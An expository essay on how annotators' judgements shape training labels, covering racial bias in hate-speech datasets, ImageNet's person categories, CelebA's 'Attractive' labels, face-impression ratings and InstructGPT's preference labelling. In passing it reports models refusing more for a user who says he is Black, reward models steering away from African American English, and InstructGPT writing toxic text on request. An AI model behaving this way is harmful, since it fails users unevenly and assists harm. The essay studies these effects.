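In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for the source of such scores in two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. Thomas Davidson and colleagues had built one by starting from 1,000 terms in an online database of hate speech, and Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues the other.

Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with a program trained on 60 million tweets and census data on race in the places those tweets came from. They measured how closely the labels in two datasets tracked dialect, trained a classifier on each dataset, and ran both classifiers on tweets from outside those datasets, including some by survey participants who had stated their race.

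| | Davidson dataset | Founta dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 24,783 | 99,996 |
| Label | Offensive | Abusive |
| Label's correlation with AAE | 0.420 | 0.355 |
| False alarms, AAE tweets | 46.3% | 26.0% |
| False alarms, White-aligned tweets | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Average predicted probability, new AAE tweets | 38.7% | 24.6% |
| Average predicted probability, new White-aligned tweets | 18.5% | 11.4% |
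| Average predicted probability, Black authors | 20.0% | 10.8% |
| Average predicted probability, white authors | 13.5% | 7.4% |

A false alarm here is a tweet that received the label from the classifier but not from the annotators. In the Davidson dataset, the separate hate-speech label was almost uncorrelated with AAE (−0.06). Annotators had mostly labelled the AAE tweets offensive, a looser category.

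The problem did not show in the Davidson classifier's accuracy, which was 94.3% on AAE tweets and only 87.5% on White-aligned ones. Accuracy on AAE tweets could be this high because annotators had labelled nearly all of them offensive. If the classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets not labelled offensive, but made errors on only 5.7% of all AAE tweets, then those not labelled offensive were at most 0.057 / 0.463, or about 12%, of the total. A program that called every AAE tweet offensive would therefore have been at least 88% accurate on them.

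The false-alarm rates also take the annotators' labels as correct, so the 46.3% covers only the mistakes that the classifier added to theirs.

One weakness is that the program inferred dialect from words, some of which also attract offensive labels. Sap and colleagues therefore recalculated the correlations, leaving out each word in turn. Almost all of them persisted. The exception was the correlation between AAE and the "hateful" label in the Founta dataset, which fell from 0.141 to 0.047 when they removed tweets containing a form of the n-word that Black speakers often use among themselves. The survey tweets avoid this weakness because their authors had stated their race. For these tweets, the classifiers' probabilities were about 1.5 times as high for Black authors as for white authors, compared with about twice as high for AAE as for White-aligned English. One would expect a smaller gap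 by race, since Black authors don't write every tweet in AAE.

The pattern extends beyond these two collections. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found evidence of racial bias in all of them.

### Telling annotators about the author

Sap and colleagues next tested whether annotators would judge AAE tweets differently if they knew more about the speaker. They gave 1,351 tweets from the two datasets to three groups of crowdworkers, and five people from each group judged each tweet. One group saw only the tweet, one saw the tweet and its likely dialect, and one saw the tweet and its author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

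| Information shown | Offensive to you? | Could it offend anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

When "maybe" was counted as half a yes, both kinds of information significantly lowered annotators' scores for whether a text could offend anyone. Only information about race significantly lowered their scores for whether it offended them personally.

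But the instructions also told annotators that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave two examples from AAE. The version about race included two sample tweets by Black authors, both marked as not toxic. Annotators may simply have followed these hints, much as Parmar and colleagues' question writers copied the patterns in the examples they were given. About three-quarters of the annotators were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that wanting not to seem prejudiced could have influenced the annotators' answers.

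So guidelines can change how people label AAE, but the experiment can't show that annotators understood individual tweets better. They may have become more lenient towards all AAE tweets, including abusive ones. Sap and colleagues had no panel of AAE speakers to identify the abusive tweets, and they did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the study can't show how much the extra information would have reduced false alarms.

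### How correct labels could produce the same correlation

The way researchers collected the tweets could link AAE with offensiveness even if every annotator had labelled them correctly. Suppose Twitter contains 10,000 tweets in each dialect, and 500 in each are offensive. A keyword search finds 400 of the offensive tweets in each dialect. It also picks up harmless tweets that contain a search term, 400 in White-aligned English and 100 in AAE. In the dataset, 80% of the AAE tweets are then offensive, compared with 50% of the White-aligned tweets. A classifier could then learn to treat AAE as evidence that a tweet is offensive, as early toxicity models did with the word "gay".

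Something like this probably happened to some extent. Simple models trained on the Davidson dataset gave negative weights to "charlie", "bird" and "yankees". Sap and colleagues explain that these words appear in the hate-speech database but usually have harmless meanings.

Perspective's scores support the same conclusion. They correlated with AAE at 0.31 in the Davidson dataset and 0.45 in the Founta dataset, but at only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets from the collection used to study dialect. The same tool scored all three sets, so the difference must come from the tweets. Part of it may be purely statistical, because a correlation shrinks when few of the tweets are in AAE.

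Sampling can't explain why labels changed when annotators received more information about the same tweets. But it could still account for much of the original correlation. Several comparisons would help to separate the two explanations:

| Comparison | Expected result if sampling is responsible | Expected result if annotators misjudge AAE |
|---|---|---|
| The usual annotators label random tweets | The link mostly disappears | The link remains |
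| AAE speakers and other people label the same tweets | Similar labels | AAE speakers call fewer AAE tweets offensive |
| The usual annotators label matched sentences in both dialects | Similar labels | Harsher labels for AAE |
| Researchers train a classifier on each group's labels for the same tweets | Similar false alarms | More false alarms from the usual annotators' labels |

Comparing random tweets also requires assuming, as Sap and colleagues did, that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other. Comparing sentences matched for meaning avoids this assumption, provided that AAE speakers confirm the matches.

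*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, cites a comparison similar to the last one, but for other groups. Al Kuwatly and colleagues trained models on the same texts with labels from different groups of annotators, and the models' performance differed according to the annotators' first language, age and education.

### Racist beliefs, free speech and politics

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, compared Black and white annotators. They asked 641 Americans, 13% of them Black, to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were in AAE, five expressed prejudice against Black people, and five contained swearing.

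Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. This is only weak evidence against the idea that white annotators in general misread the dialect. With about 83 Black participants, a difference had to exceed roughly 0.23 standard deviations to be significant, and the observed difference was 0.14. The AAE posts were also fairly mild, and a participant's race does not establish whether they speak AAE.

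Participants' beliefs predicted their ratings better than their race did. The researchers measured racist beliefs with questions about denying racial inequality and resenting minorities. They also asked how strongly participants valued the freedom to say offensive things and how harmful they thought hate speech was. The table shows how these attitudes correlated with ratings of racism.

| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts | AAE posts |
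|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Valuing free offensive speech | −0.47 | Not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) |
| Seeing hate speech as harmful | 0.53 | Not significant |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Racist beliefs therefore accounted for about 33% of the variation in participants' ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were, but less than 1% for the AAE posts. Such beliefs were much more strongly linked to overlooking racism than to penalising the dialect.

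A follow-up with 571 posts and 173 annotators was closer to how companies collect labels. Two Black annotators, two white liberals and two white conservatives rated each post. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. The difference in racism ratings was more than twice as large for posts with the reclaimed form of the n-word (a coefficient of 0.47) as for AAE posts in general (0.21). Annotators who held more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist.

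A pool with many such annotators would therefore pass some racist posts and flag harmless ones by Black authors. Sap and colleagues looked for signs of this in Perspective. On anti-Black posts, its scores had a correlation of 0.29 with racism ratings from people high in racist beliefs and 0.17 with those from people low in them. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers describe the comparison as a pilot. It also doesn't show what Jigsaw's annotators believed, because the scores of a tool that detected slurs but missed subtler prejudice could correlate with prejudiced raters' judgements even if no such raters had labelled its training data.

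### Stereotypes about the people in a post

Whom a post is about may also influence an annotator, whatever its dialect. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) examined this at three stages: individual labels, majority labels and classifier errors.

To study individual labels, the researchers asked 857 Americans to rate the warmth and competence of eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims, women and liberals. The participants then judged whether 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, were hate speech. Earlier annotators had disagreed about all of these posts. For each extra point of competence that participants gave a group on an eight-point scale, they labelled 3% more of the posts about it as hate speech. Someone who gave a group the highest rating would label about 23% more posts as hateful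 than someone who gave it the lowest. Perceived warmth had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that people are more willing to protect groups they respect.

They next studied 27,665 Gab posts that 18 trained annotators had labelled. Since they had no stereotype ratings from these annotators, they measured how closely each group's name was associated with words for competence and warmth in Wikipedia text. Annotators again agreed more about posts that mentioned groups associated with competence. But the majority labelled fewer of these posts as hateful, the opposite of the pattern among individuals.

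Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues offer two explanations. One concerns the trained annotators, who were mostly young, educated and liberal, and whose training had stressed the harm that hate speech does to marginalised groups. The other is that people on Gab attacked some groups more often than others, whereas the 56 posts had been balanced between groups. In that case the majority labels could follow a stereotype without any annotator being biased.

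Finally, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier on these labels, each 100 times on different portions of the data. All three wrongly flagged more posts about groups associated with less warmth and competence in Wikipedia's language. Those based on BERT always flagged harmless posts that mentioned "bisexual" but rarely flagged those that mentioned "Buddhist". The results for missed hate speech varied between classifiers.

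The three studies do not trace the same stereotype from annotators to classifiers. The people who reported their stereotypes did not produce the training labels, and the later studies measured stereotypes in Wikipedia's language. The classifiers could have learned the associations from the majority labels, the mix of posts, or BERT's pretraining text. A direct test would have people with different stereotypes label the same large set of posts, then compare classifiers trained on each group's labels.

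### How much an annotator's background predicts

Differences between groups don't necessarily help to predict what one member will say. Assuming that they do is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) studied 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 annotators. They started with a model that learned each annotator's habits, then added information shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexuality. The resulting model predicted ratings no better than one that put annotators into random groups.

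This is a demanding test because the model could already learn from about 22 ratings per annotator on average. Race was not among the traits, and the comments covered toxicity in general. Orlikowski and colleagues expected group information to be more useful for comments about the groups themselves.

A later study, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), removed two of these limitations by including race and by testing a fine-tuned language model, Llama 3, on annotators it had not seen before. Across five tasks, including offensiveness and politeness, giving the model these annotators' age, gender, race and education barely improved its predictions over the text alone. These details did help with annotators the model had seen in training, but mainly those whose combination of details was unique and so identified them individually.

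In the ten datasets that Hu and Collier (2024) studied in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, annotators' characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in ratings. By comparison, people's characteristics explained 72% of the variation in a survey about voting for president. In one of the ten datasets, the larger set of posts from *Annotators with Attitudes*, annotators' background and attitudes explained 4.5% of the variation, and differences between posts explained about 57%.

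Hu and Collier's figure need not conflict with the correlation of −0.57 between racist beliefs and ratings, because the two measure different things. The correlation used each person's average over five similar posts, which smooths out much of the noise. Hu and Collier's figure is for single ratings and includes the large differences between posts. Characteristics explain 0.045 / (1 − 0.566), or about 10%, of the variation that remains once those differences are removed.

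Their method also gives each characteristic the same effect on every post. Suppose conservatives rate anti-Black posts half a point lower than liberals do and AAE posts half a point higher. If a dataset has equal numbers of the two kinds of post, the average difference is zero, and politics appears to have no effect.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, designed a measure to avoid this cancelling. It identifies posts whose ratings form separate peaks, then tests whether dividing annotators by some characteristic explains the split better than dividing them at random. Across four datasets, gender and race consistently explained such splits. They also found disagreement that no grouping of the available annotators could explain, especially in datasets with about five annotators per comment.

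Annotators' attitudes towards the particular item predict their ratings better. In *Who and What?* (2026), the only two annotator characteristics that predicted ratings in all three divisions of the data were whether people were fine with seeing an item and whether they thought it should be removed. Both are so close to judging the item toxic, however, that they hardly explain the judgement.

Studies of sexism labels have produced conflicting results. In *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence*, Abercrombie, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) had 41 British crowdworkers label 400 posts. The annotators' sexism labels did not correlate significantly with their authoritarian attitudes (0.08) or their support for social hierarchy (0.42). White annotators labelled significantly more posts as sexist.

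The lack of a significant link with attitudes is weak evidence that none exists. A correlation of 0.42 among 41 people would have a p-value of about 0.006, but the reported p-value is 0.14, which suggests that the calculation included only about 14 people. The result for ethnicity is also fragile, because it was one of five demographic tests and had a p-value of 0.02. As with the small groups in Los Angeles, a few people's habits could have produced it.

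Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, found links between workers' attitudes and their labels among 109 American crowdworkers who each labelled 30 tweets. People with more "benevolent" sexist attitudes, such as the belief that women need men's protection, labelled more tweets as hate speech (a correlation of 0.48). When asked for a simple yes or no, right-leaning workers flagged 41.5% of tweets and left-leaning workers 28.9%. Conservatives had been less likely to see racism in anti-Black posts, but they cannot be assumed to be more lenient in general.

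Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine other workers, whose answers suggest why attitudes may matter less in paid annotation than in a survey. Several said they followed the client's definition even when they disagreed with it, because the client could refuse to pay them. A vague definition left more room for their own views.

A dataset can have a harmful bias even when annotators' group membership says little about how each of them will label. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by 0.2 standard deviations in their average rating. Group membership then explains only about 1% of the variation in ratings and barely helps to predict a person's next label. But if a company hires only from the harsher group, its average label will be 0.2 standard deviations higher than if it had hired only from the other.

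### Moderation systems and chatbots since 2025

The 2019 classifiers were small networks trained on a single dataset. Many platforms are now turning to large language models, which can apply a written policy, so the old false-alarm rates are a poor guide to current systems.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four moderation systems, four general-purpose language models and Perspective on reclaimed slurs. They used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post. No system reliably matched the community's judgements, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities.

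For systems that accepted instructions, the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. This changed the reasons the models gave more than their decisions. By contrast, Sap and colleagues' crowdworkers had changed their labels after reading a similar explanation.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the annotators were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while a moderation system such as Llama Guard 3 judged only whether the post was safe, without that information. The general-purpose models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The test also covers only AAE sentences that contain a slur, and most sentences in the dialect do not.

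Grammar alone can still affect a language model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open-weight models were more likely to continue AAE text in Standard American English than in AAE. Using several negatives to express one, as in "ain't nobody", triggered this most strongly. The models failed to follow the speaker's dialect, which is different from judging it offensive.

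In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, requests about race, religion, gender and politics. The models refused more often when a user said he was Black, but almost never when the request was in AAE, which is the reverse of what the older classifiers would suggest. Their answers to AAE requests were also closer to the reference text, though more negative in tone. The researchers wrote a single AAE instruction for all the requests, which began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so real speakers may get different results.

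Annotators' preferences may influence reward models more directly. These models learn from people's choices between chatbot replies, then score new replies during a chatbot's training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on AAE texts than on equivalent texts in what they call White Mainstream English. The models often gave AAE texts lower scores and steered conversations away from the dialect, even when the user had written in it.

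Annotators who disliked AAE could have caused this, but so could a shortage of AAE in pretraining text, which toxicity filters may have made worse. To test whether the annotators were responsible, researchers could ask AAE speakers and other annotators to choose between the same pairs of replies, then train a reward model on each group's choices, starting from the same pretrained model. If both reward models penalised AAE equally, replacing the annotators would not be enough to fix the problem.

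## Labelling people's traits from their photographs

An annotator who judges from a photograph whether a stranger is honest, religious or in debt may have no evidence at all, because the trait may not be visible. Even an annotator who mistakes a dialect for an insult has read the words in question. Researchers have nevertheless built large image datasets with labels for traits like these and trained models on them.

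### From dictionary nouns to strangers' photographs

ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million images first presented in 2009, helped start modern computer vision. Its creators wanted to illustrate as many English nouns as possible. They took the nouns from WordNet, a database that groups synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, in which a coffee table, for example, is a kind of table. Of the 21,841 groups that ImageNet illustrates, 2,832 are kinds of person.

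*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how these nouns became labels. ImageNet's creators typed each noun into image search engines. Only about 10% of the results were correct, so they paid workers on Mechanical Turk to clean them up. A worker saw one noun, its definition and a set of candidate images, and clicked on every image that showed the noun. An image entered the dataset once enough workers had accepted it.

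ImageNet's workers were given a noun and decided only whether each photograph illustrated it, rather than judging for themselves what kind of person was in the photograph. Yang and colleagues note that people tend to answer yes to such questions, and that search engines return the most distinctive pictures. A search for Bahamians, for instance, returns people in traditional costume. ImageNet's creators required more agreement for nouns that were hard to picture, but there were so many candidate images that some usually passed.

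In *Excavating AI* (2019), Crawford and Paglen publicised some of ImageNet's labels for people. A child in sunglasses was labelled a "failure, loser", a woman asleep on a plane a "snob" and a man eating a sandwich a "selfish person". The dataset also had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, although a person's face doesn't show their academic rank. Crawford and Paglen compared this labelling to physiognomy, the discredited belief that a person's character shows in their features. They also trained a model on only the person categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could upload a photograph of themselves and see which label it gave them.

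ImageNet Roulette showed that a model can learn such labels, but most models that used ImageNet were not trained on them. Researchers mainly used a subset of 1,000 categories from an annual competition, and Yang and colleagues counted only three categories of people in it: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

### Offensive, non-visual and usable categories

Yang and colleagues sorted the person categories in two steps. Twelve graduate students first flagged every category that seemed unsafe, because it was offensive in itself, like a slur, or because it could offend when applied to the wrong person, like "orphan". Crowdworkers then rated how easily each remaining category brought a picture to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The researchers treated any category with an average rating below 4 as non-visual.

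| Decision | Categories | Images | Examples (average rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 | Slurs, orphan, Zen Buddhist |
| Safe but non-visual | 1,081 | 443,547 | Hobbyist (1.20), job candidate (2.64), bookworm (3.77) |
| Usable | 158 | 133,697 | Cashier (4.20), skier (4.50), rock star (4.86) |

Less than 6% of the categories remained. They had been tested for how easily people could picture them, but a word can be easy to picture even when nobody could recognise an example. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, although daughters look like any other women or girls. "Bridegroom" also scored 5.0, because of an image that Yang and colleagues call highly culturally biased. They acknowledge that it would have been more relevant to ask how well a picture can identify a member of the category, but they measured ease of imagining because psychologists had established procedures for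 doing so.

The researchers also trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories, with 700 training images for each. It correctly identified 63.8% of test images in the usable categories and 53.0% in the non-visual ones, compared with 0.7% for random guessing. Some of the non-visual categories, such as folk dancer, have visible signs. But the classifier also reached 89% on "ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times), because many of the images showed old artefacts.

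High accuracy on images held back from training is poor evidence that a trait is visible, because a search engine's choice of pictures can create a pattern for the model to learn. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) use the term "conceptual overfitting" for the underlying mistake, which developers make when they fit a complex construct to data that barely represent it or are unrelated to it.

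In January 2019, the ImageNet team disabled downloads of everything except the competition subset. It offered the full dataset again in March 2021 on a redesigned website. The new release has 2,674 fewer categories, the same number that Yang and colleagues had marked as unsafe or non-visual. The team also blurred the faces of 562,000 people in the competition images, according to VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact*. The blurring helps with privacy but does not change any labels.

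Crawford and Paglen argued that deleting offensive terms could not fix ImageNet, because deciding what pictures of people mean is itself political. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) object to any sorting of human identity into fixed categories by appearance, which they call "automated essentialism". This objection is much stronger for "daughter" than for "skier", since a photograph can show somebody skiing. Yang and colleagues suggest a partial answer when they ask whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball", which describes what is in the picture without assigning the person an identity.

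### Who counts as "attractive" in CelebA

In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) introduced CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each labelled yes or no for 40 attributes, including "Eyeglasses", "Young", "Male" and "Attractive". The only detail they gave about the labelling was that a professional labelling company did it.

*Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017) reports, from emails with one of CelebA's creators, that the company used 50 paid women and men from mainland China, aged 20 to 30, for three months. The paper estimates that each made about 50 decisions a minute, but if they worked eight hours a day, seven days a week, four a minute would have been enough to label every image once. Either the estimate is wrong or about twelve people judged each image. None of these papers gives the number of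 judgements per image or the instructions annotators received.

For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two new annotators independently label 1,000 CelebA images. The two annotators disagreed about eyeglasses on 3 images and about attractiveness on 377. If each called about half the faces attractive, as in CelebA's own labels, their kappa for attractiveness (agreement corrected for chance) was only about 0.25.

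CelebA's own labels are more consistent. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of images showing the same photograph of a face, and the "Attractive" labels differed in 482 of them, which gives a kappa of about 0.81. The company's workers may have shared a standard because they were similar in age and background, or the same worker may have labelled both copies, but neither explanation gives other people a reason to accept the standard.

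That standard appears to differ between women and men. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) grouped the other attributes that tend to occur together. One group combines youth with makeup, jewellery and smiling. Another combines grey hair, a receding hairline and a double chin with facial hair and neckties. The table gives the share of images labelled attractive, with sex as CelebA's annotators perceived it.

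| | Youthful, made-up bundle | Ageing, masculine bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 74.7% | 5.9% |
| Men | 28.4% | 9.9% |

Between the first bundle and the second, the odds of the label fall by a factor of 47 for women and 3.6 for men. The figure for women is imprecise because, judging from its standard error, only about 120 images of women fell into the second bundle, and about 7 of those had the label. The women in that bundle are also unusual, and may differ from the men in it in many ways besides sex. The larger fall for women fits a double standard that media scholars have long described, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

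Models trained on the labels learned related patterns. Park and He predicted "Attractive" from the other 39 attributes with 79% accuracy. When they trained separate models for women and men, smiling and lipstick generally raised women's scores but lowered men's. Being chubby lowered women's scores and made little difference to men's. An image classifier matched the labels for 92% of older men and 81% of young women. The figure for older men is probably higher because so few of them were labelled attractive, so a model that almost never predicted "Attractive" would still match most of their labels.

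CelebA is still a common test for methods meant to make models fairer. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists 16 studies that used it, and Park and He describe it as central to recent fairness research. One of the earlier studies, *Fairness GAN* (2018), took "Male" as the protected trait and "Attractive" as the outcome, which it explicitly treated as the labeller's judgement. Such work often aims to equalise the rate of favourable predictions between groups. But a model could label half the women and half the men attractive while penalising signs of age more heavily in women. Park and He therefore recommend examining the standard behind the labels instead of imposing equal rates.

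### A million impressions of people who do not exist

In *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022) set out to model people's impressions of faces. They generated realistic faces with a neural network trained on 70,000 photographs, and selected 1,004 of these faces for the study. More than 4,000 crowdworkers rated them on 34 traits, from age and hair colour to trustworthiness, intelligence and belief in God. In each session, a worker rated faces on one trait, using a slider between descriptions such as "trustworthy" and "not trustworthy". The researchers did not define the traits. They collected at least 30 ratings of each face on each trait, just over a million in all.

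The network represents every face as a list of 512 numbers. For each trait, the researchers fitted a linear regression that gives each number a weight, as the Oakland team had done with features of officers' speech. On faces left out of the fitting, the models explained between half and four-fifths of the variation in average ratings for most traits. This was close to the limit set by disagreement among the raters.

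The researchers can also use the same weights to alter a face. Adding a multiple of the weights for trustworthiness to a face's 512 numbers and generating the picture again makes the face look more trustworthy, partly because it smiles more. Making a face look smarter sometimes gives it glasses. In 20 experiments with about 1,000 new participants, the researchers shifted real and synthetic faces up or down on ten traits. Ratings rose with the shift in every experiment except the one meant to make real faces look more familiar.

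A synthetic face doesn't belong to a real person, so a rating of its trustworthiness can't be right or wrong about anybody. The models still predict the ratings well because raters share ideas about what a trustworthy person looks like. Peterson and colleagues write that the inferences reflect the raters' shared biases and stereotypes, and have "no necessary correspondence" to the character or abilities of the people the images resemble. About 71% of their raters were White, and most were American.

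Impressions of real faces are not much better evidence of people's traits. *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces* (Keles, Lin and Adolphs, 2021) describes them as mostly invalid or of unknown validity, and Sutherland and Young (2022) say they have limited accuracy at best. *Interpretation of Appearance* (Wolffhechel, Fagertun and colleagues, 2014) reports that several personality traits showed in faces slightly more than chance would predict. But the study's model could not reliably infer personality from faces, and it predicted first impressions better.

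Suppose ratings of trustworthiness correlate at 0.1 with how honestly people behave, and a model's scores correlate at 0.9 with the ratings. If the model's errors are unrelated to honesty, its scores correlate at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 with honest behaviour and explain less than 1% of the variation in it. The model would therefore be almost useless for predicting honesty, even though it predicts the ratings very well.

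### What a column called "trustworthy" leaves out

A training file normally stores only a short name for each label. That name usually describes the person in the picture, although the data record what somebody else did:

| Label | What people actually did | How to check the trait itself |
|---|---|---|
| "Assistant professor" (ImageNet) | Accepted a search result as an illustration | Look up the person's job |
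| "Attractive" (CelebA) | Answered yes or no for a labelling company | Ask other viewers, having decided which ones matter |
| "Trustworthy" (Peterson and colleagues) | Moved a slider after seeing a synthetic face | Observe a real person's conduct |

Attractiveness arguably consists of how viewers respond to somebody, so the label "Attractive" mainly leaves out whose response it was. Trustworthiness also depends on what a person does, which nobody in the study observed. A developer who sees a model accurately predict a column called "trustworthy" could easily and mistakenly conclude that the model detects trustworthy people.

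A longer name, such as "rated trustworthy by American crowdworkers", would make that mistake less likely. Park and He similarly write "female-perceived" for faces that CelebA marks as not male. Better names take little effort, but they can't stop a company that knows what the scores measure from using them to judge people anyway.

### Why model impressions at all

There is a good case for modelling even inaccurate impressions, because people act on them. Peterson and colleagues cite research linking facial impressions to election results and criminal sentences. *Face evaluation*, a later account of this line of research, says it originally aimed to find the features that drive such judgements. A psychologist could use a model like this to make the same face look more or less trustworthy and test whether mock jurors treat it differently. Peterson and colleagues also mention using such models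 to train people to overcome stereotypes. For these purposes the model should reproduce the raters' biases, because without them it would not describe how people judge faces.

But an average rating doesn't fully describe even how people perceive faces. According to *Face evaluation*, complex judgements depend heavily on who is judging and on how that person responds to particular faces, so researchers also need models of individual raters.

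A researcher could use these scores to check whether a company tends to hire people who look trustworthy to strangers, but the company could also use them to screen applicants' photographs, which would apply the raters' stereotypes to every applicant. Peterson and colleagues warn that their models could perpetuate the biases they measure, and that subtle changes to a photograph may be hard to detect. They argue for openness so that others can develop defences, and for considering regulation.

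All three datasets remain fairly easy to obtain. In 2025, Engelmann and Nissenbaum listed ImageNet among the large public datasets readily available to developers, and anyone who downloaded its original person categories before 2019 may still have them. The ratings and synthetic faces from *Deep models of superficial face judgments* are on GitHub, a public site for sharing code and data. The researchers are also the inventors on two American patents for predicting and manipulating impressions of faces. The second, *Data-Driven, Photorealistic Social Face-Trait Encoding, Prediction, and Manipulation Using Deep Neural Networks*, dates from 2023.

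## Helpful and harmless replies: preference labels in chatbot training

Peterson and colleagues could alter a synthetic face until people rated it more trustworthy. Chatbot developers do something similar with text. They ask people which of several replies is better, train a model to predict the answers, and then adjust the chatbot until its replies score well. The annotators' tastes then shape what the chatbot writes, whereas a toxicity classifier only sorts what other people have written.

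Developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT from GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often did not do what its user wanted.

### What "better" meant for InstructGPT

OpenAI trained its model in three steps. It first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example replies that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, and a reward model learned to give the preferred reply in each pair the higher score. In the last step, the language model wrote new replies, the reward model scored them without any human labels, and the training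 algorithm made high-scoring replies more likely.

The method worked well by its own measure. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

The instructions described a good reply as helpful, truthful and harmless, but these aims conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but told them that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more in most tasks for the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a different standard from the one used in the evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they put off the difficult design decisions involved in teaching a model to refuse requests. The resulting model followed most instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model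 of the same size.

The instructions were mostly prescriptive, in Röttger and colleagues' terms, because all contractors had to apply OpenAI's standard. But for borderline cases, OpenAI told them to consider which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which depends on their own taste.

### About forty contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Two of its selection tests measured how often candidates agreed with OpenAI's researchers, one on which texts were sensitive and the other on how to rank replies. The researchers also graded candidates' own replies to sensitive prompts, and asked which topics and cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech about. Once hired, contractors could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Selecting people who already agree with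 the researchers makes the labels more consistent, but also makes the researchers' views harder to challenge. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the model towards the preferences of these contractors and of OpenAI's researchers, not towards human values in general.

Nineteen contractors answered a survey about themselves. The largest groups were Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%) and American (17%). About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a degree.

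The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Two people choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time, so this is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.45. Earlier OpenAI projects had similar rates, such as about 73% for comparisons between summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Even the researchers agreed with each other on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion can raise agreement by correcting mistakes, but also by leading people to adopt a colleague's taste.

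OpenAI tested whether InstructGPT's reward model had merely learned individual contractors' habits by dividing the contractors into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the groups they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%, so individual habits mattered little. But like the newspaper's test on held-back labels, this test could not reveal a bias that all five groups shared.

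To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons. A single label doesn't show whether other contractors would have chosen differently, whereas the labels from the newspaper's five annotators show when they split 3–2.

### Pay and workload

Annotators' working conditions can affect what they notice. Checking a reply's facts takes longer than judging its tone, so someone paid per item has a reason to skip the checking. OpenAI paid contractors by the hour for *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions using a web browser. They spent about ten minutes on each comparison, on average.

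In the InstructGPT survey, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that they were paid fairly, and about a third found the work repetitive. The survey was voluntary and anonymous, but the contractors' client ran it, and about half of the contractors did not take part. The results are also weak evidence about crowdworkers on other projects, who may have no contact with the researchers.

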